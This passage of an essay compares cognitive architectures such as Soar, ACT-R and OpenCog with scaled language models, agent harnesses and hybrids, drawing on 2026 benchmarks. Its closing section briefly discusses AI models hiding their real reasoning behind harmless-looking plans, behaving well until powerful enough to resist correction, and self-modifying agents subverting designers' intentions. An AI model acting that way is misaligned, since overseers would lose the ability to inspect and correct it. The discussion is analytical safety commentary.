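Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73 per token (a word or part of a word). A thousand times as much computation would give about 1.24. The formula doesn't show which abilities come with a given loss, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities.

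Gwern also described a "weak scaling hypothesis" and attributed it to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under this hypothesis, AGI requires finding the right algorithms module by module, and each module can then be scaled up. This is close to a cognitive architecture with learned parts, so only the strong version would make architectures unnecessary.

### Sutton against language models

Sutton himself doesn't think language models are the answer. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world if it acts. It also has no goal, he argues, so in normal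 use it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing.

Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point, with learning from experience added on top. Models trained this way had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because an agent can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world. He granted that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but said it had always failed in practice.

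So far the evidence favors Patel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's 2026 model to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the model's gains extend beyond mathematics to operating ordinary software. Sutton's prediction could still come true, since it concerns where such methods will reach their limits.

In July 2026 Richard Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". He wants to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts. He still gives language models some credit, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

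His alternative, described in *The Oak Architecture*, is itself a design with fixed components for learning, planning and control. Oak stands for "options and knowledge". The agent constructs a feature of its situation, makes achieving that feature a task, and learns a way of behaving that achieves it (an "option"). It then learns what usually follows from the option and uses that knowledge to plan. An agent that had learned to notice whether a door is open might practise opening doors, find that a door usually leads to another room, and then plan a route in terms of doors instead of motor commands.

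Oak is therefore effectively a cognitive architecture, though it isn't called one. It differs from Soar as programmers have used it in that nobody writes Oak's content. In a lecture at MIT reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said an agent must become more complex while it runs, because the world is too big for designers to supply the abstractions in advance. But Oak is still only a plan. Sutton admitted that nobody can build it yet and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

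### What scaled models could do by late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 graphics processors. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Five days later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that Huang had gone further than Brockman. Huang's company sells the processors used to train such models, and according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such declaration of the year.

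The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compiled the evidence a week after the launch. Astra's scores included:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 41.4% |

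The Society replied to Brockman and Huang that neither had given a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Proposals range from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and nobody has tried Astra on all of them. The Society's objection is valid, although it has a stake in the dispute because its chair, Goertzel, is building a rival system. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. He argues in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that even the first large language models were general, though not very capable, because someone could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

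If AGI means doing roughly everything people can do, a system that fails more than half of an office-automation benchmark probably isn't AGI. But it is much closer than anything Soar or OpenCog has produced. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 75 minutes per task in simulations, compared with roughly 40 for Astra.

AI has since moved from mathematics benchmarks to open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. He had worked on it with the company's Claude model for about six weeks. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that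 three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that the algebraic complexity classes VP and VNP differ, a conjecture from 1979. Neural networks did not achieve these results alone, since people chose the problems and Lean is a hand-built symbolic program, but cognitive architectures played no part.

Brockman also described something like the bitter lesson happening within a single year. 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁* that OpenAI's staff had written "skills" that showed its models the right way to do things inside the company. Some of these made Astra perform worse, because it found better methods than the ones people had written down. This is the pattern Sutton would expect, although Brockman gave no figures and the skills were content, not architecture.

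No classical architecture seems to have a comparable score on any of these benchmarks. A Soar agent without a language model could hardly attempt most of them, since it would first have to understand unrestricted English.

### Rosenbloom's comparison

Rosenbloom, who helped to create Soar and later built Sigma, has explained why the two traditions are so hard to compare. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, separates an architecture from the full system that results once it has content. He then asks which side does better on each of several criteria, and the answer usually reverses between the two levels:

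| Criterion | Better as a bare architecture | Better with content |
|---|---|---|
| Range of abilities or tasks | Cognitive | Generative |
| Completeness | Cognitive | Generative |
| Clarity | Generative | Cognitive |
| Expressed as general principles | Generative | Cognitive |

Compared with generative systems such as language models, cognitive architectures have more of the mechanisms a mind seems to need, such as several kinds of memory, learning during use, and the ability to reason about their own reasoning. But their builders write much of the content by hand, so each system covers only a few kinds of task. Generative systems have far more content because they learn it from enormous amounts of data. Rosenbloom concludes that any single generative system has a "huge power advantage" over any individual cognitive system, where power means the range of problems a system can handle.

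A generative architecture is also easier to describe, because it needs only a small set of equations. Rosenbloom suspects that it is simpler partly because it leaves things out. Once trained, a generative architecture contains masses of numbers that nobody can readily interpret, whereas a person can read a production rule.

Rosenbloom reports "essentially no success" in developing useful benchmarks for cognitive architectures, and he thinks a key reason is that each one falls short in its own way. Language models, by contrast, are all broad enough to take the same test. His explanation is fair, but after four decades the field still had no common measure of whether it was approaching AGI.

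The comparison consists of judgements and includes no measurements. Rosenbloom has spent his career on cognitive architectures, so his concession about breadth is more persuasive than his claim that generative architectures lack important mechanisms. He singles out online learning (learning during use) and deliberate reasoning as gaps.

Rosenbloom's claim about deliberate reasoning has become much less plausible. He conceded in 2025 that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, added a limited form of it. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis has more than a limited form. Rosenbloom could reply that the underlying network still has no separate mechanism for search, and that the model learned to reason using its own output. That may be correct, but such a mechanism looks less necessary if training supplied the ability without it.

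His other claim has held up better. A model like Astra can use whatever appears in its current context, and it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3 by playing. But ordinary use doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store its long-term knowledge. A Soar agent, by contrast, keeps a new rule from the moment chunking creates it. It remains unsettled whether AGI needs this kind of learning or whether written notes and frequent retraining would be enough.

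Rosenbloom also suggests that scaling might suit even psychologists, because it may be easier to make a broad system accurate than to make an accurate system broad. His example is Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3 that researchers trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments. ACT-R's modellers instead start with models that closely fit human behaviour on particular tasks. Centaur competes with those models at predicting what people will do, but it helps much less with explaining why, because nobody can point to the part of Centaur that corresponds to a fading memory.

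### Replies from the architects

Goertzel accepts that next-token prediction could in theory lead to superhuman intelligence given unlimited resources, but he argues in his 2026 post *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that it can't with realistic resources. He adds that returns have flattened, and that ten times the training computation now brings only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. He also says that memory across sessions comes from programs around the models, not from better models.

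Gwern had raised the resource objection in 2020, and only experience could answer it. The scaling hypothesis included diminishing returns from the start. In the formula for GPT-3, ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 10%. The case for scaling depends on how much ability each reduction brings. Goertzel gives no source for his figures, and the results of autumn 2026 don't look like a plateau. He told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, but the Riemann proof came two months later.

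Goertzel has a stronger case when he argues that next-token prediction alone is insufficient. The leading laboratories now add large amounts of reinforcement learning, which suggests that they reached the same conclusion. But they mostly addressed the problem with more training, not with the inference rules and attention mechanisms that he recommends. His point about memory supports building an architecture around the network more than it supports OpenCog in particular.

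Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants an architecture made almost entirely of learned parts. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes six modules. A perception module estimates the current situation, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts what those actions would lead to, and a cost module scores the outcome, so the actor can revise the plan before the system acts. The other two are a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task. Soar's look-ahead works similarly, but people usually write its model of the world. LeCun wants a neural network to learn that model from video and other observations, predicting abstract features of what comes next instead of every pixel.

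Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is the best-known test of the idea. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new settings 65% to 80% of the time. This is evidence that a learned world model can support planning, but the range of tasks is tiny compared with Astra's. In an interview with 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton counts the company LeCun founded in 2025 among those now betting on learning from experience. The best argument against LeCun's view is that language models have learned to plan in many domains without a separate planning module. His case is strongest for physical action, where text is a poor substitute for experience.

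**Joscha Bach** based his MicroPsi architecture, in which needs and emotions direct what an agent attends to and does, on the work of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. When he criticized Astra in September 2026, he told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to consume the whole internet or use so much computing power on the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. This complaint has little to do with missing modules. It is a good objection to the idea that today's models are an ideal form of intelligence, but an inefficient approach could still lead to AGI, and no hand-designed architecture has come close to the system Bach describes.

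Doubts about scaling were common outside this group too. In a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The panel reported in March 2025, 18 months before Astra, so its figures may not describe what researchers think now. The question was also only about scaling. Someone could doubt that scaling would suffice and still expect the missing piece to be a better way of training networks, with no role for Soar or OpenCog.

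## Do agents and hybrids built on language models bring cognitive architectures back?

Even people who expect scaling to reach AGI rarely run a language model on its own. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so developers put it inside a program that stores its memories, gives it tools and calls it repeatedly. This program is called a harness, and the model and harness together form a language agent. A harness has memories, a control process and often a way of learning, which are the parts of a cognitive architecture. If AGI needs a harness, large networks may need an architecture around them, even if Soar and OpenCog could never reach AGI on their own.

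### Language agents in Soar's terms

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common way of describing these agents, called CoALA, and took most of its parts from Soar. CoALA has the same working, episodic and semantic memories as Soar. Its procedural memory, which holds skills, includes both the model's weights and the harness's code. The agent can act on the outside world, or internally by retrieving a memory, reasoning with the model or writing to long-term memory. On each cycle it proposes actions, may evaluate several, selects one and carries it out.

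The framework rests on an analogy between language models and production rules. A production system in its original form rewrites one string of symbols as another. Similarly, a language model extends a prompt X by adding a continuation Y with probability P(Y | X). The model therefore resembles a huge set of rules that nobody had to write, and methods for controlling rules might work for it too. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is loose because people can't read a model's weights as they can read rules.

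One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Suppose it has already learned to make a stone sword and has no current task.

1. The model reads a text description of the situation from working memory and proposes an objective, such as fighting a zombie.
2. The agent searches its procedural memory, a library of small programs that it wrote earlier, and retrieves the one for making a sword.
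3. The model writes a new program for fighting zombies, which calls the sword program if the agent has no sword.
4. The harness runs the program in the game and puts the outcome in working memory.
5. On the next cycle, the model judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the agent adds the program to its library. If not, the model revises the program and tries again.

Soar would compare any rival operators before acting, whereas Voyager proposes one program at a time. Voyager's learning resembles chunking, since solving a problem once gives it a reusable skill. But it stores the whole program that worked and doesn't trace which conditions the program's success depended on. Voyager did better with its library of stored skills than without it.

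That result involved a 2023 model, and Sumers and colleagues expected stronger models to change which parts an agent needs. An agent has less need for a separate memory if its model can read much longer texts. They also imagined a future model that lists possible actions, simulates each one and picks the best without a separate program controlling those steps. Reasoning models now do some of this, so parts of today's harnesses may be temporary, much as Sutton would predict.

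### What agent builders have rebuilt

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) examines how much of the old designs the new agents contain. Fan and Lan compared ten architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, CLARION, LIDA and Sigma, with eight families of software for running agents and 42 more specialised systems, all dating from before 27 July 2026. They gave little weight to shared labels such as "memory" or "planning". They rated each match from 0 (a similar idea) to 4 (a working mechanism that adapts with experience), based on what triggers the mechanism, what it changes and whether the outcome affects later behaviour. They rated separately whether the builders had taken the idea from the older architecture.

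For nine of the ten architectures, at least one modern system ran a version of a mechanism characteristic of that architecture, though usually with no record that its builders had borrowed it. This is some evidence that the mechanisms solve real problems, and it is more independent than the agreement between Soar and ACT-R, which grew out of the same work. It also suggests that engineers can arrive at these mechanisms without studying cognitive architectures.

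Fan and Lan found five combinations that no system in their sample had put together:

- a single rule that weighs how accessible a memory is, how long it takes to retrieve and how much it will help the next action (from ACT-R)
- an impasse that opens a protected subproblem and ends in a new rule (from Soar)
- competition for a small shared workspace, in which the system learns from results what to let in (from LIDA)
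- a lasting commitment to a goal, with set conditions for reconsidering it and a monitor that can change the method without changing the goal
- an estimate of uncertainty that follows a decision through every stage and controls how much effort to spend and when to stop

Suppose a coding agent's program crashes because two libraries conflict. Existing systems each handle part of this problem: one classifies errors and looks up a repair, another can return to an earlier state and try again on a copy, and a third writes itself a lesson after failing. A Soar-like agent would combine these steps. It would pause the main task, try repairs in a separate workspace, bring back the one that worked, and store a rule that applies only when the same conflict recurs. A written lesson such as "install the older version" doesn't specify when it applies, so following it could break the next project.

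Copying this chain is difficult because Soar finds the conditions by tracing back through the rules that fired, and a language model leaves no such trace. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by letting Soar do the chunking while a language model supplies knowledge. The system, which wasn't in the review's sample, makes recommendations to users, so it doesn't show that the method would work for agents in general.

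Fan and Lan did not measure whether any of the five combinations would improve performance, and they present them as hypotheses to test. Agents may lack these combinations because they don't need them. Fan and Lan's ratings are also provisional, because no second person has rated the systems independently.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

Even a simple harness can make an enormous difference. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses. The standard one carried forward only the notes that the model chose to write. The other kept the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.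 Those two scores come from different settings for how hard the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better, and cost less to run, at the lowest setting with its reasoning state kept than at the highest setting without it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had already seen with GPT-5.6 Sol.

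These results suggest that what surrounds a model matters, but they don't support Soar in particular. Neither harness had production rules or impasses. The better one mainly stopped discarding work that the network had already done. The standard harness, with its explicit notes, was if anything closer to Soar's working memory, and it scored lower. A test of whether a Soar-like design helps would add one of Soar's mechanisms to the better harness and compare results with and without it, using the same model and budget. ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't work for testing this with Astra, which has almost no room left to improve on that benchmark.

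### Joining language models to Soar, ACT-R and CLARION

Several groups have combined language models directly with the classical architectures, but none of these projects has tested anything close to general ability. One obvious use for the language model is to write the content that people used to write by hand.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, had language models write Soar rules for water-jug problems, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. (Fill the small jug and pour it into the large one, then do the same again. The large jug has room for only 2 more litres, so 1 litre stays behind.) A model writes rules from a description of the problem, and Soar runs them. A critic, also a language model, then reads the record of the run and suggests corrections, and the cycle repeats. The researchers used 100 problems and two leading models, one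 from Google's Gemini series and one from Alibaba's Qwen series:

| Source of the rules | Problems solved | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| People (basic rules) | 84% | 27,019 |
| Model, given one example | 55–66% | 20,344–20,670 |
| Model with feedback from Soar and the critic | 86–91% | 14–16 |

The shortest possible solutions averaged about 8 cycles. Removing the critic's feedback cut the success rate by 23 percentage points. But a weak baseline contributed a lot to the thousandfold reduction in cycles, because the hand-written rules were deliberately simple and did little to guide the search.

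Yuan and colleagues also found that a smaller Gemini model with their system beat a larger one without it, and concluded that good design can matter more than scale. But the smaller model had the advantage of repeated attempts and feedback. They also didn't test how well a model did when it solved the puzzles directly or wrote an ordinary search program. The experiment therefore shows that language models can program Soar for one type of puzzle, but not that Soar makes them more capable.

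In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite direction, training a language model on ACT-R's decisions. They built an ACT-R model of a factory manager who must choose whether to save time in pre-assembly or assembly while keeping defects low. With practice, the simulated manager moves from a novice's strategy to an expert's. They ran the model for 2,012 decisions, turned records of its reasoning into vectors, and used these to fine-tune Meta's Llama to choose between the two options.

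The combined system, LLM-ACTR, did better than language models that used chain-of-thought prompting. That comparison can't separate the benefit of ACT-R's reasoning from the benefit of training on the task. The task was also extremely narrow. Wu and colleagues note that an ACT-R model can't generalise across tasks even within one field, so the language model would need a new ACT-R model to learn from for each kind of decision.

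Ron Sun makes a much broader proposal in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (2025), which is to replace the small networks in CLARION's implicit level with language models. He concedes that the small networks can't hold anything like a person's store of intuitive knowledge. The explicit level queries the language models and checks or overrides their answers. Suppose someone in an unfamiliar house asks the agent for a knife. The agent has no explicit rules about this house, but a language model suggests trying the kitchen. If the agent finds a knife there, the reward adjusts the model, and CLARION can extract an explicit rule for next time.

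Sun presents a design with imagined examples and reports no experiment, baseline or score. He argues that language models capture intuition and need explicit reasoning beside them. When critics point to models that excel at mathematics, he replies that a trained mathematician can also see an implication before working it out. That may be true, but it weakens his case for adding explicit reasoning. If trained intuition can produce long proofs, CLARION's rules need to contribute something else, such as reliable checking, and nobody has measured whether they do.

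Laird's group uses language models as a source of knowledge for Soar agents. Yuan and colleagues describe a strategy in which the agent collects several answers from a model, checks them against its situation, repairs faulty ones and selects the best. The group has also used models to bring problem descriptions closer to a form that Soar can search, and has proposed adding a network that learns from the agent's own experience. This work addresses Rosie's dependence on a human teacher. But Yuan and colleagues judge that research combining language models with Soar has consisted mostly of concepts and preliminary experiments, and the group has tested its methods on particular robot tasks and puzzles.

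### Gary Marcus and symbols that models invent

The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, has argued for years that AI should be neurosymbolic, combining neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. He wants these systems to have symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of what exists and how it behaves. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he counted AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a neurosymbolic success. He also cites a robot study in which a neurosymbolic system solved a three-block puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for a neural one. However, the puzzle suits symbols unusually well because it has few objects and exact rules.

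Astra gave Marcus better evidence. In his "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", which the forum user gleem quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models. ARC Prize's account supports his claim. Astra invented a compact notation for the games and used it to record where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make in what order. When it could also run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements, then checked its predictions against what happened.

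Supporters of scaling can reply that nobody designed this notation or wrote these programs for Astra. A trained network produced them because they were useful, which is the approach Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson". Marcus could answer that the programs still needed a programming language designed by people. Astra is good evidence that explicit symbols help with reasoning, as Marcus argues, but it is also evidence against the idea that people must design the symbolic part of the mind.

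Marcus has also argued from the mistakes that models make. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he offered to bet that he could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, declined because he agreed that Marcus could. Alexander argued that the next version usually fixes the particular failures people complain about, so a list of them is weak evidence about whether scaling has reached a limit.

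Purely symbolic programs remain far behind. AlexNot, from 2026, scored 13.33% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require a solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Solving any of them without a trained network is an achievement, but Astra has nearly completed its successor, ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver must also discover the goal.

### Would a readable architecture be safer?

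Some writers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) favour language agents for a different reason. Seth Herd, for example, argues that an agent is easier to inspect if it keeps its plans and memories in readable form. Someone could spot a harmful step before the agent takes it, or delete a false memory. A harness can also limit what the agent may change. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a shop assistant that can record its conversations with customers but can't edit the stock list or its own code.

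The main objection is that the model inside the harness stays opaque. The reason it writes down for a choice may not be what determined the choice, so a harmless-looking plan doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Readable plans are still worth having because they can expose mistakes and careless intentions, but they offer much less protection against a model that has learned to hide what it is doing.

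In Astra's results, the better of the two harnesses preserved reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. This adds a commercial problem, because developers have a strong incentive to use hidden reasoning if it works that much better than visible notes.

Goertzel is more optimistic than many alignment researchers. He thinks people can learn to make AGI safe by building early systems and studying how they behave. In a 2010 essay, he rejected the "scary idea" that an AGI that hasn't been proven safe would almost certainly destroy humanity. Critics answer that a system may behave well while it is weak and stop once it is powerful enough to resist correction.

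OpenCog's explicit graph of beliefs and programs should make such studies easier than a neural network alone would. But Hyperon can rewrite its own code, which weakens that advantage. Sumers and colleagues warn that agents can introduce bugs or subvert their designers' intentions when they change their own procedures. The new code's readability would help only if people kept checking it.
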